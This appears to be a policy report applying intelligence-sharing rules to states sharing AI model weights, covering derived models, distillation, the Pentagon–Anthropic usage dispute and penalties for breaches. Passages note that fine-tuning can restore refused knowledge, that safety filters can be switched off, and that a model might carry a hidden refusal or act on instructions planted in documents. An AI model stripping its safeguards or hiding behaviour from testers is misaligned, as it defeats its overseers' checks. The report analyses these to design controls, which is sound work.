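| Ordinary output | Not derived | Not derived | Not derived | Not derived |

#### Descent of weights

Descent is the clearest of the four because it depends only on whether B's training started from A's weights. Engineers have ways to test for this, though a determined recipient can try to hide it. The amount of later training makes no difference, which makes enforcement easier but can look unfair when B has done most of the work.

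In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, released a model called Composer 2, which turned out to be based on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had come from the base. On that figure, Cursor had used three times as much computation as Moonshot, but Composer 2 would still have counted as derived under a descent test because it was built from Kimi K2.5.

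#### Share of training compute

A compute test tries to correct that unfairness by releasing a model once the recipient has contributed enough. Suppose A trained its model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and B fine-tunes it with another 10<sup>23</sup>. B has added:

10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent.

If the agreement released models to which B had added at least 25 per cent, B would have to do 1,250 times as much training to qualify. The test correctly leaves B's version under A's control. Even such a small addition, though, can change what A agreed to. B might have used the extra training to teach the model to find flaws in the software that runs power stations. If A had approved C to receive the original, it would have judged the risk of a model without that ability.

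In the January 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a little training can change a model a lot. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from an experimental Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and raised the model's correct answers on AIME 2024 from 8 out of 30 to 15. At the processors' full speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, that is at most 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Training the original Qwen model took roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The fine-tuning therefore added less than a thousandth of one per cent to the computation.

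Thirty questions is a small test, and the fine-tuning probably brought out skills that Qwen already had more than it taught new ones. Fine-tuning can also improve a model less than expected. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had trained its open-weight gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that the result was still less capable than o3, a closed model it had released that April. A should treat the amount of computation, whether small or large, as weak evidence of how much the training changed the model, and ask B what the training was for.

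Distillation causes a worse problem, because A's share depends on which training the parties count. Suppose B trains a model of 30 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of output from A's model. On the same estimate, this takes 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup>, operations. If the parties count only training done on the new model's own weights, A's share is zero. If they also count the training of A's model, A's share is more than 99.99 per cent. Measurement cannot settle which rule is right, so the parties would have to choose one, and they might as well state directly whether distilled models count.

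#### Retained capability

A test of capability asks how much of A's advantage has passed to the new model. One way to measure it compares three scores on the same exam: *S*<sub>A</sub> for A's model, *S*<sub>D</sub> for the disputed model, and *S*<sub>N</sub> for the best similar model that B could have made without A's help. The retained share is:

(*S*<sub>D</sub> − *S*<sub>N</sub>) ÷ (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>N</sub>)

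DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives the figures needed to calculate the retained share, because the company also trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers. On AIME 2024, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the distilled model 72.6 and the version trained without R1 47.0. The retained share is (72.6 − 47.0) ÷ (79.8 − 47.0), or 78 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the corresponding scores were 71.5, 62.1 and 55.0, giving a retained share of only 43 per cent.

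So with a threshold of 50 per cent, the choice of exam would decide the case. The parties would also disagree about *S*<sub>N</sub>, since B has a strong incentive to claim that it could have built an excellent model unaided. B could also train the disputed model to do badly on the exam. An independent developer might match A's model without having used it, so a high score can't prove derivation.

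Capability is more useful for deciding which derived models A can safely ignore. Suppose B uses A's model to label a million emails and trains a small spam filter on the labels. The filter is distilled from A's model, but it has no capability that A needs to protect, so a minister in A should not have to approve its transfer to C.

#### Contract terms

Developers of open-weight models already have to define derived models in their licences. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models used a definition close to what A needs. It covered modified versions of Gemma and any other model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly, but expressly excluded the outputs themselves.

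Other companies have set different terms for derived models. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using its outputs to improve other large language models. Meta began allowing this with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required developers who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation outright. Companies that want many users have reasons to give up control over derived models, but a government supplying a few allies may not share those reasons.

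A contract can also give separate permissions for separate activities. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a US government paper on policy options, describes a "structured access" regime that would determine who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. The paper also suggests that a government agency could review model licences before a developer releases the weights. A could divide permissions in the same way among B's ministries, perhaps letting some run the model but not alter it.

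A contract binds only those who accept it. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so A might have no claim against a company in C that obtained a derived model without signing anything. B should have to get C's signature on the same terms before any transfer, and C should have to do the same with the next recipient.

### A definition for states A and B

The best definition probably combines descent with contract terms, and uses capability only to grant exemptions. A and B could agree on the following:

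1. A derived model is any model whose training started from A's weights, or that includes them in whole or in part, however much B has changed them.
2. An add-on trained on A's model counts as a derived model. B may share it without asking only with holders whom A has approved for that use.
3. A model also counts as derived if B deliberately trained it on outputs of A's model to reproduce that model's abilities.
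4. Ordinary outputs do not count, and B may share them like any other government document.
5. A exempts small models for narrow tasks, if they fall below an agreed score on tests of dangerous abilities.
6. When B asks to transfer a derived model, it states what the further training was meant to achieve, however little computation it took.

The third term includes the word "deliberately" because much of the text online now comes from AI models, and a developer that collects billions of pages will include some of their outputs without knowing it. If any quantity counted, A could claim most of the models that B will ever train. A numerical limit would not work well either, because *s1* needed only 1,000 examples. The drawback of requiring deliberate use is that A would have to prove what B intended, and the best evidence would be in B's own files.

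Control over derived models should end, like control over the original, once openly published models have caught up with them.

### Can a model have a tearline?

A could give B a second version of the model that is cleared for wider release, as an originator supplies a tearline with a sensitive report. B could then give that version to C without asking A for permission.

A tearline version of an AI model would be much harder to produce than a tearline report. An officer writing a tearline leaves out the source, and if this is done well, readers cannot recover it from the text. A developer can train a finished model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and further training can make it accessible again.

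Leaving the material out from the start seems to work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., August 2025) tested this by removing text on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did about as well as usual on other subjects, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training on biology texts. However, these were small models, and they could still use dangerous information when a user included it in the question. A government that used this method to get a cleared version of a frontier model would also have to pay for much of the training twice.

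Reading a set of outputs is not a reliable way to clear it either. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and asked it for lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the lists, which never mentioned owls. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases. B could therefore check every line of a training set before sending it to C and still pass on an unnoticed trait of A's model, at least if C trained a model from the same family.

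### Who owns B's additions

Ownership and the right of consent can belong to different parties. Under American nuclear agreements, a country can own the plutonium from its reactor and still need US permission to separate or export it. Similarly, under Meta's Llama licence, someone who modifies the model owns the modifications, but Meta still owns the original and the licence still governs how the modified model may be used.

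A and B could adopt the same principle. B would own its training files, add-ons and test results, and A would have no right to a copy of them. A would keep its veto over the transfer of any model derived from its own. If B gave A a copy of the fine-tuned version, B would also become an originator, and A would need B's consent before passing it on. Park and Sandhu's ticket suits this arrangement because C would have to bring A proof that B had agreed.

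A would gain some practical power over what B had made from its secret files. If B's ministries had spent five years adapting A's model to their archives, B could not share the result with C until A agreed, even if C badly needed it. A would have no veto over the files themselves, which B could still give to C to train another model.

B can limit this dependence by keeping the training data and a record of each step, so it can repeat the work on a different base model. The 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the earlier example would take about three days on 1,000 H100 processors running at 40 per cent of full speed. Preparing the data and testing the result would take longer, and a weaker base might not learn as much. B could still show A that refusing a transfer would only cause a delay. The third term of the definition would still apply, so B could not use answers from A's model to train the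 replacement.

A's inspection of the fine-tuned model is the greater danger to B's secrets. A will reasonably want to test what the new version can do before consenting to a transfer, but models memorise some of their training text, and a tester with unlimited access can try to extract it. Cooper and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised some books almost in full, including the first Harry Potter novel. Popular books appear in training data many times, so a ministry memo that appears once is less likely to be recoverable, but B's security officers will probably not want to rely on that.

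B should therefore run the tests on its own computers, using questions that A supplies, while A's inspectors watch but see only the scores. If A distrusts B's scores, the two could train a separate version of the model for C without B's secret files. This would also remove most of the risk of C's staff extracting B's secrets.

The files may contain other countries' secrets too. If B trained the model on intelligence from state D, giving the model to C or returning a copy to A could disclose D's information to a third party. B would need D's consent under the ordinary third-party rule, and D's reports probably carry no caveat that mentions training. B should settle this with D before the training starts.

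## Limits on how a recipient may use what it was given

State A may let state B keep a report or a model but still object to how B uses it. Intelligence services restrict use as well as distribution, originally because an arrest or air raid that acts on intelligence can expose its source, just as a leak can. Some now also restrict use to avoid sharing the blame for what the recipient does.

### Asking before acting

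In Britain, a police force or ministry may read a GCHQ report but needs GCHQ's permission before doing anything that could reveal where the information came from. Officials call such use "action on", a term that covers arrests and searches and can also cover less obvious steps, such as asking a foreign police force a question.

Suppose GCHQ intercepts a call about cocaine in a particular shipping container. If customs officers open only that container, the smugglers will wonder who told customs and may change their phones. The officers therefore tell GCHQ what they want to do, when, and how they would explain it. GCHQ might agree only if they search the whole row. If the intercept had come from the NSA instead, GCHQ would have to ask the NSA before agreeing.

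The practice predates the phrase. During the Second World War, Allied commanders in the Mediterranean who knew a convoy's route from Ultra would send an aircraft to spot it before they attacked, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had discovered it.

The procedure is workable because officials read far more reports than they act on.

### Evidence and detention

Many caveats forbid the recipient to use a report in court, where the defence could ask how the prosecution knew. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 imposes a similar limit for most communications intercepted in Britain, generally barring evidence and questions that would suggest an interception took place. Investigators instead treat the intercept as a lead and look for evidence they can produce openly, such as camera footage.

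Other conditions protect people. British guidance in force since 2020 sets a presumption against sharing intelligence when officers see a real risk that doing so will lead to torture or unlawful killing. For some lesser risks, officers can ask the foreign service for assurances about how it will treat a detainee.

An assurance is most useful when the supplier can check it. In 2018 the British Home Secretary agreed to give American prosecutors evidence against two members of Islamic State without asking for a promise that they would not face execution. The UK Supreme Court ruled in March 2020 that this broke data protection law. That August the American Attorney General promised not to seek the death penalty. Britain then handed over the evidence, and both men later received life sentences. Britain could easily check that promise because American courts pass sentence in public, but a promise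 not to use an AI model for surveillance would be much harder to check.

### The drug boats

On 11 November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. For years Britain had sent such information to a joint task force in Florida, according to Firstpost, and the US Coast Guard had used it to board the boats, detain the crews and seize the drugs. In September the American military began destroying boats instead, and it had killed 76 people by the time of the report. CNN's sources said that British officials thought the strikes were illegal and had halted the sharing more than a month before the report.

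Neither government confirmed this. A British spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Britain does not comment on intelligence matters and that the United States is its closest security ally (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). Downing Street did not deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. The US government denied a suspension and said its strikes complied with the law of armed conflict, according to The Defense Post's *UK Halts Caribbean Drug-Ship Intel Sharing Following US Strikes*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false.

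The report of a British halt therefore rests on anonymous sources. The lack of a British denial adds little support, since the government declines to comment on most such stories. The evidence that other partners were uneasy is better. A letter from two Democrats in Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), quotes a public order by Colombia's president to suspend intelligence contacts with American security agencies while the strikes continued. It also quotes the heads of the Dutch intelligence services, who had said in October that they were sharing less with the United States, though their concerns went well beyond the boat strikes.

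Canada reportedly chose to attach a caveat to its intelligence instead of halting sharing. According to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025), CNN's sources said Canada would keep working with the Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. The caveat preserves cooperation on arrests, but a boat's position is equally useful to a Coast Guard cutter and an armed drone. If several countries report the same boat, Canada may never learn whose report led to a strike. A halt doesn't depend on how the recipient handles the information, which may be why Britain preferred one.

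Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that states have a legal duty to stop such support. Arguments of this kind usually rest on the principle that a state shares responsibility for an unlawful act it knowingly assists. State A could face the same claim if B used A's model to choose targets, so A has a legal reason to restrict how B uses the model, even if it trusts B to keep the weights safe.

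But A could not copy the British remedy, because B would still have a working model, whereas a boat's position is out of date within hours.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how strongly a state may resist a supplier's limits on use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's terms. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

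Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms after it delivered a model. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as a state that has handed over a model's weights.

When Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as asking in his memorandum for models "free from usage policy constraints".

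Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without the limits.

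Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude.

The Pentagon argues that a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. On this view, a company can decline to sell to the military but should not sell and then keep a say in operations.

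Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation made under one law, along with the wider bans, because she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. The second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

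The DC Circuit majority worried that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The two rulings can both be right about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits, even though they seem to disagree. The company could not change a model after delivery, but it could have trained refusals into the next one before delivering it. The Pentagon tested each new model before approving it, and Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why its tests would miss a hidden bias. Testing would probably catch a consistent refusal, but it is less reliable for one that appears only in rare circumstances.

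On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request.

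State A would have one advantage over Anthropic, since B could not bar A's businesses from working with A's own government or compel them under B's emergency laws. But B could make the same argument as the Pentagon and look for another supplier. If A were the United States, B might also ask why it should accept limits that the American government had refused from an American company.

If B offered "all lawful uses" as a compromise, A would gain very little, because B could change its laws or interpret them in a way that A rejects. For example, the United States considers the boat strikes lawful and British officials reportedly do not, so a term permitting all lawful uses would not have resolved their disagreement.

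### What a deployment clause would have to settle

A deployment clause sets out what B may do with the model while B has it. It should first specify tasks by what the model does. "Defence" is too broad, because it covers both translating a manual and selecting a target. A and B could permit a long list of ordinary tasks and forbid a short list of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's government terms did.

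The forbidden tasks need definitions that an official can apply. "Mass surveillance" could mean searching the phones of 50 suspects or tracking everyone in a city. The clause could instead forbid B to analyse a person's private data unless an official has individually named that person under a legal power. For weapons, it could require that a named officer approve each target and have enough time and information to reject it. B's lawyers would still find gaps in this wording, but fewer than in a ban on "mass surveillance" or "autonomous weapons".

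The list of users would build on the approved offices in the consent procedure. Because the Pentagon's wording extended to subcontractors whom Anthropic might never have heard of, B should name each contractor, limit it to work for B, and make it sign the same terms. A general ban on foreign staff would be simple, but it could exclude the engineers who keep the system safe. B could instead list the posts that foreigners may hold and what each post can have access to. For example, someone who types questions into the model needs no access to the stored weights.

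The model's location matters even if B's own staff run it. If B rents computers in state C, C's courts can order a search of the building and C's technicians may be able to copy the weights. The clause should limit B to listed sites under its own control and specify whether embassies, ships and troops abroad count as such sites. B will probably want to include at least some of them.

Connections to tools are easier to overlook. A model that can only write text might draft a repair for a faulty power station. With access to the station's control system, it could carry out the repair, or cause a blackout by mistake. B would not have changed the model's weights or general purpose, so a rule on fine-tuning or a broad purpose limit might not apply. The clause should list the kinds of system to which B may connect the model and require consent for new ones, much as American arms law requires consent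 for a new purpose.

The clause should also specify which safeguards B must keep running. Some refusals are trained into the model, but filters that check requests and answers are usually separate programs, which B could switch off. In return, A should disclose every refusal it has deliberately trained into the model and let B test for them before accepting the model. This would address much of the American appeals court's concern about systems that fail unexpectedly.

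Monitoring is harder to agree on because B's prompts may contain its secrets. A possible compromise, based on Claude Gov's risk scores, is for B to keep the full records on its own computers and send A monthly totals of high-risk requests by category. If the totals looked wrong, inspectors from both countries could examine a sample at B's site. A would still depend on B to record everything, but B would find it harder to falsify detailed records for years, across several offices, than to break a promise that nobody checks.

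The clause also has to specify when B must stop using the model and how quickly. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude even though it had just called the supplier a security risk, which suggests that a state cannot safely drop a model in a week. A could require B to end a forbidden use at once but allow 180 days to remove the model completely. If A withdraws the model because of a dangerous fault, B should disconnect it from weapons and control systems immediately. Unless A can revoke the keys remotely, it will have to rely on B to comply.

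### Access for state C without a transfer

Suppose B keeps the weights on its own computers and gives accounts to state C's interior ministry. If the ministry's 2,000 analysts each use 100,000 tokens a day, they need 200 million tokens a day, or about 7,000 a second over an eight-hour day. A few racks of modern processors could probably supply that. C's analysts can then translate intercepts, write software and search files about as well as B's can.

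A rule that covers only transfers would not apply, because no weights have moved. C would still depend on B for the service. But if A had refused C a copy because it feared what C's police would do with the model, the accounts would defeat most of the refusal's purpose.

The American order of June 2026 avoided this gap because it covered any access by foreigners. But that approach is too broad for B, whose hospitals and tax offices also serve foreign residents. A better test is who decides what the model works on:

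| What B does | Who directs the model | Should A's consent be necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives C's agencies accounts | C | Yes |
| Lets a C officer seconded to B use it for B's work | B | Only if the post is not on the approved list |
| Answers an occasional question from C | B | No, if the task is permitted |
| Runs the model for C every day under a standing arrangement | C, in practice | Yes |
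| Offers a visa helpline that C's citizens use | B, through the helpline's instructions | No |

A standing arrangement for B to run the model on C's requests should be treated like giving C accounts, because B could otherwise have a few clerks paste in whatever C sent. Emergencies are an exception, since the consent procedure already lets B run the model for C and report to A afterwards.

A can approve hosted access for C more readily than a transfer, because B can end hosted access. The agreement should require B to end C's access if A asks, and should bind C to the same list of forbidden tasks. It should also forbid C from reselling the access or passing it to a fourth state.

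### Limits in advance or consent for each use

"Action on" might suggest that B should ask A before each sensitive use of the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed partly over something like this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. By Michael's account, the call was a way to get an exception to a written limit, but an officer would understandably dislike having to make it during an attack.

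The number of requests is a more general problem. If each of C's 2,000 analysts sent the model 50 requests a day, and only one request in 1,000 needed permission, A would still receive 100 calls a day. In each call, B would also have to describe its secret operations to A, which may know nothing about B's work. By contrast, a customs officer who asks GCHQ about a container reveals an operation to a service that already knows the underlying secret.

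A also has less to contribute to each decision than GCHQ does, because GCHQ has to consider the particular source behind each report. A's knowledge of a model is mostly general, such as how often it confuses two people with similar names or acts on a false instruction hidden in a document. A can put most of this into written limits and test results before B starts work.

Written limits also have weaknesses, because the parties cannot foresee every use and a limit that made sense for one version of a model may be unnecessary for the next. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested largely on the models' reliability, which may improve, but its objection to mass surveillance would probably become stronger as models improved. A and B should therefore record the reason for each limit, and review the limits based on reliability whenever A supplies a new version.

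Case-by-case consent is still useful for new kinds of use. If B wants to connect the model to its air traffic system, A can reasonably take 30 days to study the plan. A's approval can then cover every flight, and B should not have to ask again unless the plan changes.

In an emergency, B could use the model for a purpose that neither list mentions and report it within 24 hours, but only if B can undo the action or a person approves each step. For example, B could let the model reroute ambulances after an earthquake. The exception would not cover letting the model choose whom to shoot, because a report the next day could not undo a mistaken shooting.

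## What happens when the rule is broken

When a service breaks the third-party rule, the originator usually punishes it by sharing less with it afterwards. The service rarely faces a court or a fine.

Suppose the Norwegian service sends the Polish service ten reports a week on Russian submarines, and a Polish officer shows one of them to a third country without asking. If the Norwegians find out, they can stop the reports, leave out details that might identify a source, or restrict the reports to a few named readers. The Poles would probably lose much more than they gained by doing the third country a favour. But they may also supply Norway with reports on Belarus, which they could hold back in return. Because each side needs the other's reports, both have a reason to obey the rule, and the injured side has a reason not to punish a breach too harshly.

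### Why breaches are hard to punish

Political scientists call breaking a cooperative agreement "defection". *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (Walsh, 2007) applies the idea to partners that withhold or distort intelligence, or pass it on to others. A recipient may pass on a report deliberately, to influence a third state's policy, or unknowingly, because one of its officers secretly works for someone else.

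In many areas, states keep their agreements because breaking them would damage their reputation and lead their partners to retaliate in kind. Walsh argues that these deterrents work poorly for intelligence sharing. The recipient can pass a report on in secret, so the originator may never know. An originator that does find out can't easily warn other states without revealing what it had shared, so the offender's reputation may not suffer.

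In his view, states often deal with the problem by creating a hierarchy, in which one state makes the main decisions, supervises the other and can punish it without expecting retaliation. The weaker state accepts this in return for intelligence, money or military protection. After the Second World War, for example, the United States financed the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers who spied on the Soviet bloc. Even after West Germany became a state in 1949, CIA staff worked in each of the organization's departments, received all its reports and learned the identities of its employees. The United States supervised Britain much less closely because the two countries had similar aims, but it paid for more of their shared collection work, which gave it some leverage.

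Close supervision did not keep the Gehlen Organization secure. Heinz Felfe, a former SS officer who joined it in 1951, passed secrets to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1961. According to a CIA review of Walsh's later book, *International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), Walsh found mixed support for his hypotheses, one of which was that a state worried about defection will try to build a hierarchy.

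### The files on Maher Arar

Probably the best-documented case of careless sharing began after the attacks of September 2001, when a unit of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) investigated Abdullah Almalki, an Ottawa man it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The unit noticed Maher Arar, a citizen of Canada and Syria, when he met Almalki at a café. It regarded Arar as someone who might have useful information, and never as a suspect.

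In April 2002 the unit gave American agencies its entire database on three compact discs. Its officers did not screen the files for relevance, reliability and personal information, or attach a caveat against further distribution without the originator's consent, although RCMP policy required both. The Arar Commission, a public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor that reported in 2006, found that senior officers had explained the new sharing arrangements only orally. The unit's managers took them to mean that "caveats were down", which their superiors had not intended. The unit had also told the Americans, without any basis, that Arar and his wife were Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda.

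American officials detained Arar in September 2002 as he changed planes in New York. In October they flew him to Jordan, and he was driven from there to Syria. Syrian officials tortured him and held him for almost a year. The Arar Commission concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on RCMP information when they decided to send him to Syria, but it could not be certain because American officials refused to testify.

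The RCMP broke its own policy by sharing the discs without caveats, so this was not an American breach of Canadian caveats. During Arar's detention, the RCMP also answered American questions about him. Its answer included information from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service without that service's consent, which broke the service's caveats.

Canada bore most of the consequences. The government apologised to Arar and compensated him, according to IRPP's *Arar*. The inquiry strongly supported continued sharing with the United States, but said the RCMP should never again share national security information without a caveat. It conceded that caveats may not be legally binding in most cases, but thought that putting a limit in writing at least strengthens the moral obligation to respect it. It also said that if a foreign agency misuses Canadian information, Canada should formally object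 to both the agency and its country's foreign minister. An objection gives the originator a chance to ask how the recipient used the information and to correct mistakes in it.

A caveat might not have saved Arar, but it would have required the Americans to ask the RCMP before using the files in immigration proceedings. The inquiry assumed the RCMP would have refused if it had known he might be sent to Syria.

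### The disclosure to Russia

On 10 May 2017 President Trump met the Russian foreign minister and ambassador at the White House. Officials told reporters that he had described an Islamic State plot to them. According to Harrington (2017), the plot was to bring down airliners with explosives hidden in laptops. The intelligence came from an ally that had not agreed to share it with Russia. Bangkok Post's *Trump said to expose ally's secrets to Russians* reports that the ally had repeatedly warned American officials that it would cut off such intelligence if they shared it too widely. Trump reportedly named the Syrian city where the ally had learned of the plot, which could have helped Russia identify the source.

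The White House denied that the president had discussed sources or methods, but did not say whether he had discussed the plot. He probably broke no American law, since a president can declassify almost anything. An ally relies on the recipient's officials to follow the third-party rule, but those officials cannot stop their own head of government from ignoring it.

American officials identified the ally as Israel, according to The Week's *Israel was reportedly the source of the classified intelligence Trump revealed*. Israel's ambassador said his country had full confidence in its intelligence relationship with the United States. Two weeks after the meeting, Defence Minister Avigdor Lieberman told Israeli radio that Israel had made a "spot repair", VOA reported. He refused to say what had changed, and he also described the two countries' cooperation as unprecedented.

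Israel therefore seems to have imposed a narrow penalty, or at least a precaution, and kept the rest of the relationship. Harrington argued that a betrayal can end an intelligence relationship at once. Walsh, interviewed in Security Management's *Go with the Flow*, thought one episode would probably not end Israel's relationship with the United States, because Israel also gets a great deal of intelligence and other support from it. Publicly known events support Walsh, though outsiders can't tell what Israel stopped sending.

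### The Manchester leaks

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. British police shared details of the investigation with their American counterparts in confidence. American officials leaked the bomber's name before the police released it, and two days after the attack the New York Times published photographs of the remains of the bomb. British police, who were still looking for a possible bomb-maker, complained that such leaks could damage the investigation.

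The police then stopped sharing information on the bombing with the United States, according to the BBC, cited in Reuters' *British Police Stop Sharing Manchester Attack Information With U.S. After Media Leaks* (2017). CBS News' *U.K. resumes intelligence sharing with U.S* reports that British officials did not confirm this at first. The halt lasted about a day. DW's *UK resumes intelligence-sharing with US* (2017) reports that Mark Rowley, Britain's senior counterterrorism officer, said late on 25 May that the police were working closely with their partners again after "fresh assurances". Trump also promised a Justice Department investigation.

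The halt covered only one investigation, and the rest of British-American intelligence sharing continued. The response was proportionate and quickly produced a promise from the top of the American government, but it did not identify the person who had leaked the photographs. That would have been difficult, because explosives experts in about 20 countries could see such images on a shared database, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters cites.

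### Obeying the rule in March 2025

In March 2025 the United States used the third-party rule to pressure Ukraine, which had not broken it. After a public argument between Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, Washington suspended military aid and then intelligence sharing. The Financial Times reported that Washington had also formally barred its allies from passing American intelligence to Ukraine.

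The suspension would have been much weaker without the rule, because Britain or another ally could have forwarded the reports. Allies appear to have mostly obeyed, probably because they needed American intelligence themselves. But the evidence for this is thin, and officials told the Financial Times that allies with assets inside Ukraine would probably still pass on some material. France said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, which the rule did not cover.

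The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial satellite images. Ukraine could keep the images it had already downloaded but could not get new ones, much as a state might lose access to a hosted model but keep the answers it had already received. The United States lifted the suspension of intelligence sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

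In an agreement on AI models, the threat of losing the next model will encourage state B to obey only if obeying protects it from that loss. If state A might also cut B off over a trade dispute or a peace negotiation, B has less to gain from keeping its promises and more reason to secretly arrange another supply. A should therefore promise to withhold later models only for a breach or for a security reason that it states in writing.

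### Refusing the next model

If B gives A's model to state C, A can refuse to share its next model with B. This resembles the penalty in intelligence sharing, but models would mostly go from A to B. B would probably have no frontier model to offer A, so it could not retaliate by withholding one.

That makes it easier for A to punish B, but it also gives B less reason to care about the rule. A service that supplies reports wants others to respect originator control over them, but a state that only receives models has no such interest. Walsh points out that suppliers in one-way arrangements usually want something else in return, such as diplomatic support. If B lets A use a naval base, A may hesitate to punish B for fear of losing the base.

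A breach would also harm A more if it involved model weights rather than an intelligence report. A leaked report may expose one source, and the originator can protect its other sources before it sends the next report, but the first leak of weights can give away the whole model.

Whether the threat of refusal is strong enough depends on what B would gain and lose. On a purely selfish calculation, B will keep its promise if:

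*p* × *n* × (*V* − *W*) > *G*

Here *G* is what B gains by giving the model to C, *p* is the chance that A finds out, and *n* is the number of years A would then refuse to give B new models. *V* is the yearly value to B of having A's latest model, and *W* is the yearly value of the best substitute B could get.

Suppose *V* is 10, *W* is 4 and A would refuse new models for three years. If A is certain to find out, B expects to lose 3 × (10 − 4), or 18, so it would not break the rule for a favour worth 12. If A has only a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss falls to 9 and B would gain by breaking the rule. A better substitute has the same effect, because if *W* rises to 7, B would lose only 9 even if A were certain to find out.

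### How quickly B would fall behind

B's old copy would still work after a refusal, but it would soon be a poor substitute for A's latest model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 17 points higher than its GPT-5, released in August 2025. After a year's refusal, B's model would be almost that far behind A's latest.

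Open-weight models limit this penalty, because B could download one without asking A. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. If the index rises by 14 points a year, B would be at most 3.5 points behind with a three-month lag, or 14 with a one-year lag, however long A refused to supply it.

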